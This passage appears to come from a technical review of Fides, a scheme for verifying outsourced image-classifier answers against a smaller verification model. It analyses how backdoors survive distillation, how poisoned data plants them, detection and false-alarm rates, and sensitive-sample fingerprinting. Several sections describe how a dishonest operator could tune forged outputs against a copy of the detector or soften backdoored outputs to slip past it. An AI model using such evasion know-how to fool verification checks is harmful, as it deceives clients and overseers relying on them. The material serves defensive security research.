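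The generator is a copy of the trained service model with four extra layers. Many generators of this kind start from random noise, but this one takes a real image from the provider's private data and returns a posterior vector for it. The vector should favour a wrong class and still resemble the output of a model that has made an honest mistake. Write *D* for the detector's score, where 1 means honest and 0 means attacked, and *g*(*y*) for the probability that the forged vector gives to the true class. The generator's loss for one image is then

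*L* = −ln *D* − ln(1 − *g*(*y*))

The first term is low when the detector accepts the forgery, and the second is low when the forgery gives little probability to the true class. Suppose the image shows a cat, and compare three forgeries:

| Forged vector (cat, dog, fox) | Detector's score | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the honest answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
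| (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), a crude switch | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), a plausible mistake | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The second term stops the generator from minimizing its loss by returning the honest answer every time. It gives plausible mistakes the lowest loss instead, and these are the most important forgeries to train the detector on.

When the service model misclassifies an image, the generator can satisfy both terms of the loss by copying the service model's answer, which is honest but differs from the true label. The detector then receives the same pair of vectors twice, marked once as honest and once as an attack. This conflict should matter little if the service model is right on nearly all of its training images.

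Kumar and colleagues built two versions of the detector. The first uses both posterior vectors, and the second uses only the cross-entropy between them. The two performed about equally well, although the second can only choose which ranges of cross-entropy to accept. Unlike a single threshold, it can accept very low values along with some of the higher ones typical of natural disagreement. It also runs much faster than the first version when there are 1,000 classes.

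Training without known attacks does not protect the detector from someone who can practise against it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' test attacks, the operator trains its own verification model and uses it to shape forged answers. An operator might not need its own model. The enclave passes each client's image to the service model in unprotected memory, where the operator can see it. Edge servers may belong to people who are also clients, and every client receives the detector. An operator with a client account could submit the same image, receive the real verification model's answer, and test forgeries on its own copy of the detector until one passes. A client with a strict deadline might notice the extra time this would take.

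### Recovering the right class

When the detector rejects an answer, the client still needs a classification. Fides passes the service model's altered output and the verification model's output to another small network, which Kumar and colleagues call the re-classification model. However many classes the images have, it chooses between five descriptions of what the two models would have said without the attack:

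| Case | Service model before the attack | Verification model | Where the right class can be found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | right | right | the verification model's answer |
| C2 | right | wrong | possibly second place in the altered vector |
| C3 | wrong | right | the verification model's answer |
| C4 | wrong | wrong, with a different class | neither model's answer |
| C5 | wrong | wrong, with the same class | neither model's answer |

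The provider trains this network alongside the detector, using the generator's forgeries as input and the correct case as the label. Its accuracy on the attacks that the detector caught averaged 80% over all datasets and networks, with a high of 94% for the EfficientNet pair on CIFAR-10.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple alternative. The EfficientNet models are right on 96.74% and 96.91% of CIFAR-10 images, so they are both right on the same image at least 93.65% of the time. A network that always answered "C1" would therefore score about 94% on that dataset. The comparison is rough, because the published accuracy covers only the attacks that the detector caught. A client who ignored the five cases and always took the verification model's answer would be right on 81.7% of images, averaged over the nine combinations in the accuracy table. The re-classification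 model is useful only if it can detect when the verification model is wrong, and even in C2 the client can find the right class only if the attack left it visible in the vector.

### What the check costs

Kumar and colleagues compared Fides with two other systems that use trusted hardware. Chiron runs the entire service model inside an enclave. Slalom runs the large matrix multiplications outside the enclave and checks the results inside it with Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether *A* times *B* equals *C*, the algorithm picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

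Checking an answer with Fides was 1.7 to 25.7 times as fast as with Chiron, and 4.8 to 26.4 times as fast as with Slalom when Slalom checked every multiplication. The Slalom comparison is approximate because the experiment ran the checks one after another, which slowed them down, but left out the time to enter and leave the enclave, which would have slowed them further.

The speed comes at a price. Chiron protects the service model's whole calculation and Slalom checks its multiplications, whereas Fides only judges whether the answer looks plausible beside a smaller model's. (Cryptographic proofs of correct execution give stronger guarantees too, but take far longer.)

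In one of the three model pairs tested, the client had to wait for the verification model. DenseNet-121, running in the enclave, took 0.178 seconds longer than the larger DenseNet-201 took without protection. In the other two pairs, the verification model took less time than the service model. The server in these tests had a Xeon processor with 64 gigabytes of protected memory, far more than would be available on the laptops and phones that Kumar and colleagues also imagine as servers. On the client, the detector and the re-classification model add negligible time, running in under 260 microseconds on a phone processor, a desktop, and a small ARM processor of the kind used in connected devices.

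### If the service model already had a backdoor

Fides assumes that the provider is honest and that the public weights it starts from are clean, and Kumar and colleagues leave violations of the second assumption outside their work. A dishonest provider could train the same backdoor into both models, and attestation would only confirm that the enclave was running the intended files. An honest provider could also end up with a backdoored service model, through a few poisoned images in its training data or through downloaded weights. If the verification model inherits that backdoor during distillation, both models will give the target class for a triggered image, and the detector will find no disagreement to flag.

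Backdoors with ordinary triggers usually disappear during distillation. *INK* (2023) reports that four earlier attacks mostly failed after it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same on ImageNet for four triggers: a patch, a blended pattern, a fake reflection and a slight warping of the image. These backdoors worked on 96% to 100% of triggered images in the teacher, but on only 0.1% (the chance level) to 1% in the student. The student trained only on clean images, so it never saw how its teacher responded to the trigger. Under these conditions, Fides could protect clients even from a backdoor the provider didn't know about, because only the service model would have it, not the verification model.

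An attacker who expects distillation can build a backdoor that survives it. Lee and colleagues built one from a pattern that already occurs in many clean images. Their method searches a sample of training images for a small patch, or a set of coarse brightness and colour patterns, that is nearly the same in many of them. It then relabels those images as the target class without altering their pixels. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker inserts the same patch or coarse pattern into a new image. The student learns the backdoor from clean data because its training set includes natural images with the pattern, which the teacher assigns to the target class. In the student, the backdoor worked on 95% to 99% of triggered images.

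In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) instead used a faint added pattern that clean models almost always ignore. They trained a clean teacher on triggered images with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual. The students then trained on different, clean images, but the backdoor still worked on 93% to 99% of triggered images from CIFAR-10 and 70% to 81% from a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

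| Backdoor | Dataset and student | Success in teacher (%) | Success in student (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added patch | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.1 | 0.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| Blended pattern | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.9 | 0.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| Naturally occurring patch | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.95 | 96.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| Naturally occurring coarse pattern | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 100 | 96.7 | Lee and colleagues |
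| Faint pattern, slow training | CIFAR-10, three small networks | 99.97 | 93.1 to 99.2 | Wang and Zhao |
| Faint pattern, slow training | 50 ImageNet classes, three small networks | 99.9 | 69.7 to 81.4 | Wang and Zhao |
| White patch, slow training | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 98.5 | 75.3 | Wang and Zhao |

The white patch is the surprising entry, because the same kind of trigger vanished in Lee and colleagues' experiment. How the attacker trains the backdoor seems to matter more here than what the trigger looks like. When Wang and Zhao repeated the faint-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 with faster training, the success rate in the student fell from 97% to 34%, and to 4% at the ordinary learning rate, though the backdoor worked every time in the teacher. They suspect that slow training mixes the backdoor into the teacher's ordinary behaviour, so its answers to clean images carry traces of the backdoor.

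Using a different student architecture gives little protection. When Lee and colleagues distilled their ResNet-50 into an EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, the natural-pattern backdoors still worked on 85% to 96% of triggered images. Distilling on different images did not reliably remove the backdoors either. In students trained on COCO, another photograph collection, they worked on 100% of triggered images. The success rate fell to zero when the students were trained on 50 ImageNet classes that excluded the target class, but a provider would have to know the target class to exclude it, and the resulting model would never have seen that class.

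When Lee and colleagues lowered the weight on imitation from 0.7 to 0.5, so that training relied more on true labels, the success rate of the patch version fell from 95% to 53%, but that of the other version stayed above 93%. Fides also lowers this weight during training, which might weaken some inherited backdoors. Unlike the ordinary distillation in these experiments, it retrains only as many layers as necessary, so its inheritance rates could be higher or lower.

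A provider could exploit a weakness in the natural-pattern backdoor, which changes the labels of 3% to 5% of the training images to the target class. On ImageNet that is roughly 39,000 to 65,000 images, while a class normally has about 1,300, so anyone who counted the labels would notice. A provider who had downloaded the finished model couldn't count the training labels, but could count how often the model chose each class for clean images. The ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy fell by 2.1 and 3.6 percentage points, about as much as expected if it put every clean image with the pattern in the target class. In that case, the target class should make up about 3% to 5% of its answers instead of 0.1%.

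### Triggers that fool clean models

Some attacks on distillation succeed even though the student inherits little from its teacher. Wang and Zhao re-examined the earlier attack ADBA and found that its CIFAR-10 trigger sent 94% of images to the target class in a clean ResNet-34 and about 95% to 96% in clean students. Such a trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on almost any image. It could make the service model and the verification model give the same wrong answer even if neither had a backdoor, so comparing their outputs would not detect the attack.

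*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAR, an attack that hides a backdoor until after distillation. The teacher classifies triggered images correctly, so it can pass an inspection, but its student assigns them the target class. In Fides, this would at first cause only a false alarm, because the honest service model and the backdoored verification model would disagree. A dishonest operator who knew the trigger could then change the service model's answer to the target class, which would match the verification model's answer.

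Wang and Zhao doubt that SCAR plants much of a backdoor. They built a simplified version and got an 87% success rate in the student, but only with a strong trigger that raised the target class's probability by 90 percentage points in a clean teacher. With their own faint trigger, the rate was about 2%. They conclude that the teacher learns to resist an adversarial pattern but the student does not inherit this resistance. Their version leaves out SCAR's simulated student, so the full method could still plant more of a backdoor. For a client of Fides, it hardly matters whether the trigger works as a backdoor or as an adversarial pattern, because the verification model gives the wrong answer either way.

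### The data used for distillation

All the inheritance rates above come from students trained on clean images with correct labels. A provider using Fides distils on the same private data used to train the service model. If the backdoor came from poisoned images in that data, the verification model will train on them too. Both the labels on those images and the service model's answers match the target class, so both terms of the distillation loss train the verification model to associate the trigger with that class. Even a backdoor triggered by a plain patch, which distillation on clean images removes, would then probably pass to the verification model.

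*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) shows that poisoned data can give the student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. A clean teacher normally counteracts a poisoned label because it still assigns the image its true class. Ma and colleagues therefore altered images until the clean teacher misclassified them as the target class, then added the trigger. The teacher's output now matched the poisoned label, so the student learned the backdoor. The attack remained effective when they poisoned only 10% of the training images in the class they wanted the student to misclassify.

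A provider that no longer has its training data may distil a student model using synthetic images or images from elsewhere. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, warned that backdoors can pass to the student this way too, and proposed a defence that makes this less likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues advise developers always to test the student for backdoors, even if the teacher has passed inspection. A provider could also train the verification model without the service model as its teacher, using public weights from another source and separately collected data. This would remove most of the ways both models could acquire the same backdoor. Judging by Stanton and colleagues' results with students of a different teacher, it might reduce agreement between the two models only slightly.

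## Detection rates on backdoored CIFAR and ImageNet models

Kumar and colleagues tested Fides on backdoored versions of all three of their service models. The detector has to label each answer as honest or attacked, and it chose the right label this often (in %):

| Pair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 95.23 | 96.86 | 89.42 |
| DenseNet | 96.34 | 97.14 | 88.18 |
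| EfficientNet | 97.57 | 96.64 | 88.22 |

Accuracy weighs missed attacks and false alarms equally, but false alarms matter far more to a client who rarely or never meets a trigger. Kumar and colleagues also report F1, which weighs errors differently. It is about 95.0% for the ResNet pair on CIFAR-10 and about 88.3% on ImageNet. Readers can use the two scores together to roughly estimate how many false alarms there were.

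### How the test worked

For each dataset, Kumar and colleagues applied each attack to about 9,000 randomly chosen images. They added the intact service model's outputs for the same images to represent an unattacked service. A test of one attack therefore seems to contain about as many unattacked outputs as attacked ones.

Kumar and colleagues implemented two kinds of backdoor, one trained into the service model with poisoned images and the other added as a trojan module. The published table gives only one accuracy per pair and dataset, so readers can't tell whether one kind was easier to detect. They also don't say what the triggers looked like, how often they worked, or how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

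The attack success rate matters because comparing outputs cannot reveal a trigger that fails to change the model's answer. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a detector for triggered images sent to pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other software. The backdoor worked on 89.51% of the triggered images that the detector caught but only 48.98% of those it missed, so about half of the misses were harmless.

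Kumar and colleagues' accuracies limit what their test could have contained. With equal numbers of honest and attacked answers, the error rate on either kind can be at most twice the overall error rate. That limit is 4.9% for the EfficientNet pair on CIFAR-10, so either about 95% or more of the triggers worked, or the researchers didn't count the failures as attacks. The trigger also leaves the label correct on images that already belong to the target class. These images make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and a detector that missed them all would have scored at most 95%. All three pairs scored higher, so Kumar and colleagues probably left these images out.

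### Why a confident wrong class is easier to catch

Suppose the image shows a tabby cat and the verification model is unsure about it, as often happens with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The invented numbers below show the model's output alongside four outputs the service might return. All classes other than "tabby", "tiger cat" and "ambulance" are grouped into one.

| Answer | Tabby | Tiger cat | Ambulance | All others | Jeffreys divergence from the verification model |
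| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0 |
| Honest service | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
| Plausible forgery | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Backdoor with target class "ambulance" | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 5.11 |
| The same, softened by the operator | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 |

The backdoored answer has a high divergence mainly because of "ambulance", a class to which the verification model assigns almost no probability. The service assigns it 970 times as much, and the divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. How the verification model splits probability between the two kinds of cat has little effect, because neither is the "ambulance" class.

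The plausible forgery is also wrong, but its divergence is almost the same as the honest answer's, so a detector that uses only the divergence could not reliably tell them apart. But the operator can only forge answers this way when the verification model already assigns the wrong class a substantial probability. Such forgeries are enough to make a service unreliable, but they would not get an intruder through a door as "A. J. Buckley", because the verification model would have to rate the intruder as looking somewhat like Buckley.

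A backdoor attacker normally wants every triggered image to be classified as one fixed target class, whatever the image shows. Most of those images look nothing like the target class, so the service model's output has to differ sharply from the verification model's. This probably explains why Fides detects backdoors better than it detects careful forgeries.

### An operator who knows the defence

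Kumar and colleagues also tested the detector on output switching, where the operator edits only the posterior vector. An operator who knows how Fides works can choose the false answer to evade the detector. On ImageNet, this lowered the detector's accuracy to between 76% and 79%, roughly ten points below its accuracy on backdoors.

The detector's F1 suggests that it falsely rejects about 20% of honest ImageNet answers. If so, its accuracy of 76% to 79% means it also misses about 22% to 28% of forgeries. An operator who needs to get only one wrong answer through could expect to succeed within four or five attempts.

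An earlier version of the paper makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 between a "naive" and an "advanced" way of editing the output. The detector's accuracy was 90% to 91% on the naive edits and 83% to 86% on the advanced. On CIFAR-10, the advanced edits were no harder to detect. Models trained on CIFAR-10 are usually so confident that few images have a believable second choice for the operator to promote.

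An operator can also disguise a backdoored model's answers by editing them, as the averaging attack did in the earlier three-class example. In the last row of the ambulance example, the operator has lowered the score for "ambulance" until it only just beats "tabby". The divergence falls from 5.11 to 1.40, close to the averages of 0.94 to 1.30 that Kumar and colleagues measured when two honest ImageNet models disagreed. The detection rates for backdoors therefore apply to an attacker who returns the backdoored model's output unedited. An operator who can plant a backdoor can usually edit the output too, so a determined operator may face detection rates closer to those for informed output switching.

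### Why the rates fall on ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower rates on ImageNet to the models' lower accuracy, which makes natural disagreement more common.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the detector's scores, though. The EfficientNet service model classifies 79.73% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly above the DenseNet service model's 78.69% on CIFAR-100, but the detector scored 88.22% for EfficientNet and 97.14% for DenseNet.

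Part of the explanation may be that attacked answers on ImageNet are less distinct from honest ones. From the Jeffreys divergences that Kumar and colleagues measured on images where the two models had agreed, we can calculate how many standard deviations (of the attacked answers) separate the mean before output switching from the mean after it:

| Pair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
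| ResNet | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| DenseNet | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The separation is smallest on ImageNet for all three pairs. Models tend to spread their probability more widely across 1,000 classes, so the most probable class before the attack starts with a lower probability. That probability therefore has less room to fall, and the divergence increases less.

This still doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 results. The separation is smaller than for CIFAR-10 and the models are much less accurate, but backdoor detection is about as good, and slightly better for two of the three pairs. The CIFAR-100 backdoors may have produced their target class with unusual confidence, but checking this would require the triggers or the posterior vectors.

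### What accuracy and F1 reveal together

F1 is calculated for one of the two classes, which here means either "honest" or "attacked":

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of answers in that class that the detector labels correctly, FN is the number it puts in the other class, and FP is the number from the other class that it puts in this one. The formula leaves out correct labels in the other class, so F1 and accuracy together give more information than either alone.

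Suppose the test has *n* honest and *n* attacked answers. Let *a* be the accuracy and *r* the recall, the share of the F1 class that the detector labels correctly. Then TP is *rn*, and all the errors together number 2*n*(1 − *a*), so

F1 = *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

and therefore

*r* = F1 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − F1)

For the ResNet pair on CIFAR-10, *a* is 0.9523. F1 would be 94.99% if every error fell on the F1 class and 95.45% if every error fell on the other class. The published score is at the bottom of this range, so practically all the errors fall on the F1 class and affect about 9.6% of it. (Twice the overall error rate is 9.54%, and the small difference comes from rounding.) On ImageNet, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 20% on the F1 class and about 1% on the other. Kumar and colleagues do not report these error rates, which are calculated from the two published scores.

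The meaning of the F1 score depends on which class it was calculated for. If it was calculated for attacked answers, the detector misses one triggered answer in ten on CIFAR-10 and almost never raises a false alarm. If it was calculated for honest answers, the detector catches nearly every triggered answer but falsely rejects one honest answer in ten. Kumar and colleagues code honest answers as 1 and attacked answers as 0, and software usually calculates F1 for the class coded as 1, so the errors are probably mostly false alarms.

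The earlier version of the paper provides stronger evidence. It gives accuracy and F1 on CIFAR-10 for the two kinds of output edit and for a group of "well-known" attacks, which consists of trojans and adversarial examples. The last two columns follow from the formula, assuming equal numbers of honest and attacked answers:

| Pair | Attack | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Errors on the F1 class (%) | Errors on the other class (%) |
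| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | naive | 93.54 | 93.11 | 12.7 | 0.2 |
| ResNet | advanced | 93.62 | 93.18 | 12.8 | about 0 |
| ResNet | well-known | 87.92 | 87.75 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| DenseNet | naive | 95.33 | 95.12 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| DenseNet | advanced | 95.57 | 95.36 | 9.0 | about 0 |
| DenseNet | well-known | 88.70 | 88.95 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet | naive | 97.16 | 97.09 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
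| EfficientNet | advanced | 97.33 | 97.27 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet | well-known | 82.23 | 84.20 | 5.3 | 30.2 |

For each pair, the error rate on the F1 class hardly changes between attacks. The error rate on the other class rises from almost zero to as much as 30%. The honest answers come from the same intact service model in every test, so only the attacked answers differ. The class with the steady error rate is therefore almost certainly "honest", and its errors are false alarms. The final version of the paper shows the same pattern, with nearly constant recall for each pair in the rows that fit a balanced test.

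Fides seems to catch almost all the triggered answers in its tests, but it also raises many false alarms. In the earlier version, it missed a substantial number of cases in the "well-known" group. Most of these were probably adversarial examples, since an image altered to fool the service model may also fool the verification model, or may fool neither. But that version doesn't score backdoors separately, so they may account for some of the misses.

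Some rows don't fit the calculation. For the EfficientNet pair on ImageNet, an accuracy of 88.22% on a balanced test would mean an F1 between 86.6% and 89.5%, but the published F1 for backdoors is outside that range. The adversarial-example row for the ResNet pair on ImageNet doesn't fit either. Those tests may have contained unequal numbers of honest and attacked answers, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the 20% figure for ImageNet is less reliable than the 9.6% for CIFAR-10.

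### A simpler rule for comparison

A client could raise an alarm whenever the two models choose different labels, without a trained detector. This would catch every triggered answer unless the verification model also chose the target class. The false alarm rate would be the rate at which the models naturally disagree.

On CIFAR-10, the two ResNet models are wrong on 6.2% and 6.6% of images, so they disagree on at most about 13%. If the rule of thumb for retrained models applies to this pair, they disagree on roughly 5% to 7% of images, and the simple rule would have a lower false-alarm rate than the detector's 9.6%.

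The detector looks much more useful on CIFAR-100. By the same rule of thumb, the ResNet models should disagree on about 18% to 23% of images, but the detector's false alarm rate can be at most 6.3% on a balanced test. It must therefore be accepting most disagreements not caused by a backdoor while still catching the backdoors. On ImageNet, the rule of thumb predicts disagreement on 21% to 29% of images, but a distilled pair may disagree less often, as Stanton and colleagues' did. It is therefore unclear whether the detector's 20% is an improvement.

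### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

Half the answers in a balanced test are attacks. In ordinary use, perhaps one request in 1,000 carries a trigger, or none does. If *q* is the share of requests with a trigger, *d* the share of triggered answers that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If 1,000 of a million requests to the CIFAR-10 service carry a trigger and the detector catches them all, it also raises a false alarm on 9.6% of the other 999,000, or about 95,900. Only about 1% of the 96,900 alarms are real.

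| Requests with a trigger | Alarms that are real, CIFAR-10 (*f* = 9.6%) | Alarms that are real, ImageNet (*f* = 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 54% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

If one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. That is nearly a hundred times lower than the rate on CIFAR-10. Catching more attacks can't compensate for a higher false alarm rate, because the calculation already assumes that the detector catches them all.

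*DetectViT* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoored vision transformers, uses a test closer to ordinary conditions, with triggers in 5% of the images. It reports true and false positive rates separately. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%. If 5% of requests carried a trigger, a false positive rate of 9.6% would mean that about 35% of alarms were real.

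An answer that passes the check is much more trustworthy than an alarm. Suppose the ImageNet detector misses 1% of triggered answers and one request in 1,000 carries a trigger. Only about one accepted answer in 80,000 would then be triggered. A client who can tolerate rejecting a fifth of all answers can rely on the rest, at least for backdoors like those tested.

Resending an image to the same server does not help resolve an alarm, because an honest service will give the same answer and the detector will reject it again. The client could instead send the image to a second server running the same service model. If both servers are honest, their answers should match apart from rounding, and the client can attribute the alarm to natural disagreement. If only the first server has a backdoored copy, the second will usually return a different class for a triggered image. The second query would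 increase requests by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet. The check fails if the same attacker controls both servers or if the provider's original model already had the backdoor.

### Pooling alarms over many requests

A single alarm is weak evidence of a problem with a server, but a large number of alarms may reveal one. An honest CIFAR-10 service with a false alarm rate of 9.6% would be expected to produce 96,000 alarms in a million requests, with a standard deviation of about 295 if the requests are independent. A thousand triggered requests would raise the expected total by about 904, or 3.1 standard deviations. The provider cannot tell from the count which answers were triggered, but can use it as a reason to inspect the server.

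The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the trigger's frequency. Shifting the expected count by three standard deviations takes about 960,000 requests if one in 1,000 carries a trigger, but about 9,600 if one in 100 does. Even with that many requests, the actual count would fall below the three-deviation mark about half the time. Few clients send a million requests to one server, so clients would have to report their alarms to the provider or to each other.

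The provider would also need to know the normal false alarm rate very precisely. A rate estimated from 9,000 honest answers has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Over a million requests, that is an uncertainty of about 3,100 alarms, more than three times the increase the backdoor causes. Ordinary changes in the images could have an even larger effect. If clients sent more photographs taken at night, the two models would probably disagree more often, and the alarm count would rise without any attack.

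Counting alarms separately for each class the service returns makes a backdoor with one target class detectable with fewer requests, because all its alarms fall in that class while false alarms spread over every class. With ten equally common classes, 100,000 requests to the CIFAR-10 service would produce about 960 false alarms per class, with a standard deviation of 31. A hundred triggered requests would add about 100 alarms to the target class, a shift of more than three standard deviations, with about a tenth as many requests as before.

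The gain is greater on ImageNet. Ten thousand requests would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or two per class. Ten triggered requests would raise the expected count for the target class to 12. If false alarms were equally likely in every class, the chance that some class would reach 12 without an attack would be only about 0.14%. But some classes look much more alike than others, so false alarms are not equally likely, and the provider would need a separate baseline for each class. An attacker could also spread the alarms across classes by using a backdoor with many target classes, as TrojanNet allows.

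*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports better detection when many inputs are examined together. It tests a method on backdoored ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet. The method can check each image as it arrives, using only a set of trusted clean images, or check all the images once they are collected, using the relationships between them as well. However, it uses the model's internals, so a client who sees only outputs could not run it.

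### Later measurements

No replication of Fides from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, nor has a later study that measures how well a small verification model detects backdoors on the same datasets. Kumar and colleagues' figures therefore come from one research group's models, triggers and detectors. Most recent work on dishonest servers checks the server's computation instead of comparing its outputs with another model's.

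*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) similarly assumes that the server itself may plant the backdoor, but its method checks for this during training. The client has the training replicated and looks for a server that departs from the procedure. The method works best late in training, when the model's updates have begun to converge.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check individual answers. The server commits cryptographically to the value of every neuron it computed for a request, so that it cannot change them later. The client picks an output neuron at random and recalculates its value from the correct weights and the claimed values of the neurons feeding into it. It then repeats the check on one of those neurons, and so on back to the input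 image, and rejects the answer if any recalculated value differs from the claimed one. Checking a single random neuron works less well, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers.

This check compares the server's work with the intended model's weights, so disagreement between different models cannot cause a false alarm. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 classifiers and a language model, and it detected swapped output logits. The server needs only milliseconds for this check, whereas a full cryptographic proof can take minutes to produce. The client may miss a forgery on one request, but even if each check had only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest server, 300 independent checks would expose it with a probability of 95%.

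Anchuri and colleagues' main security argument applies when a server substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently from the intended one. A backdoored copy behaves almost identically on clean images, which make up most of the traffic, so the argument gives the least assurance for those requests. If the intended model already contains a backdoor, a server that runs it faithfully will pass every check.

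## Testing a deployed model with specially chosen images

An owner who has kept an exact copy of an uploaded model doesn't need a trained detector. If the uploaded model and the copy label even one image differently, something has changed. Finding such an image is hard because the owner doesn't know what the tamperer did.

Ordinary photographs will do if the owner sends enough of them. If tampering changes the label of a share *p* of ordinary images, the chance that *n* random images all keep their labels is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to *α*, the owner needs

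*n* = ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*)

He et al. counted how many ordinary images it took to reduce the chance of a miss to one in 10,000. The last column below lists the values of *p* calculated from their counts.

| Tampering | Ordinary images needed | Implied share of labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan in a face recogniser | 38 | 22% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 166 | 5.4% |
| Stop signs misread as "100 km/h" | 155 | 5.8% |
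| Compression of an image classifier | 252 | 3.6% |

The trojan is easy to find this way because it changed more than a fifth of the recogniser's answers to ordinary faces. A backdoor that changed 0.5% of those answers would take about 1,840 images to find, and one that changed 0.05% would take about 18,400.

### Making an image sensitive to the weights

He et al. reduce the number of queries by slightly altering photographs so that the model's outputs are as sensitive as possible to changes in its weights. They call these photographs sensitive samples. A few of them, stored with the intact model's outputs, form a fingerprint of the model.

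Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the outputs for image *x*, where *W* stands for the weights under test, and let Δ*w* be the unknown change to those weights. The ideal test image maximises

‖*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*(*W*, *x*)‖²

The owner can't calculate this without knowing Δ*w*. If the change is small, however, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

*f*ᵢ(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*ᵢ(*W*, *x*) + *g*ᵢ · Δ*w*

where the gradient *g*ᵢ = ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*W* lists how fast output *i* changes with each weight. The squared difference is therefore about Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ · Δ*w*)². He and colleagues replace this with the squared lengths of the gradients, which the owner can calculate from the intact copy alone:

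*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ ‖∂*f*ᵢ/∂*W*‖²

They write that the two are proportional, but this holds only on average, for changes equally likely to point in any direction. A change at right angles to an output's gradient leaves that output the same to first order, however long the gradient is, so a high *S* makes detection likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The owner maximises *S*(*x*) while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 255. The distance ‖*x* − *v*₀‖ from the original photograph *v*₀ must not exceed a small number *ε*, so that the alteration is hard to see. The program starts at *v*₀, computes how to change each pixel to raise *S*, takes a small step in that direction, and clips any values outside the valid range. It repeats this until the image has moved too far from the original or it has taken 1,000 steps. This took about 3.2 seconds per image in He and colleagues' tests.

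They count only the last layer's weights in *W*, because every attack they knew of altered that layer. With this choice, *S* has a simple form. Write *a* for the signals entering the last layer and *p*ᵢ for the probabilities leaving it. Leaving out a small term for the biases,

*S* = ‖*a*‖² × Σᵢⱼ (∂*p*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ)²

where *z*ⱼ are the logits. With two classes, the sum is 0.25 when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.0004 when it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Maximising *S* therefore favours images that produce strong signals and leave the model undecided. Unlike an adversarial example, a sensitive sample may get a right or a wrong answer from the intact model, as long as the answer changes when the weights do.

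### Inactive neurons and the choice of a final set

A single sensitive sample can miss a change completely. Suppose a toy model has one output, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂, where the image determines the activations *a*₁ and *a*₂. The gradient with respect to the weights is (*a*₁, *a*₂), so *S* is *a*₁² + *a*₂².

| Image | Activations | *S* | Output change when the weights change by (0.1, −0.3) | Output change when the weights change by (0, 0.5) |
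| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | (3, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | (4, 0) | 16 | 0.4 | 0 |

Image B doesn't reveal one of the changes because the effects of the two weights happen to cancel. Image C has the highest sensitivity, but it leaves the second neuron inactive, so it can't reveal any change to *w*₂ alone.

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so inactive neurons are common. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, an earlier and longer version of the same work, show the problem with the chain rule. If a weight *w* carries the activation *α* of one neuron to a neuron *u* in the next layer, then

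∂*f*/∂*w* = (∂*f*/∂*u*) × *α*

which is zero when *α* is zero. They conclude that a small change to *w* won't show in the output. With ReLU a large one won't either, since the network multiplies the new weight by zero as well.

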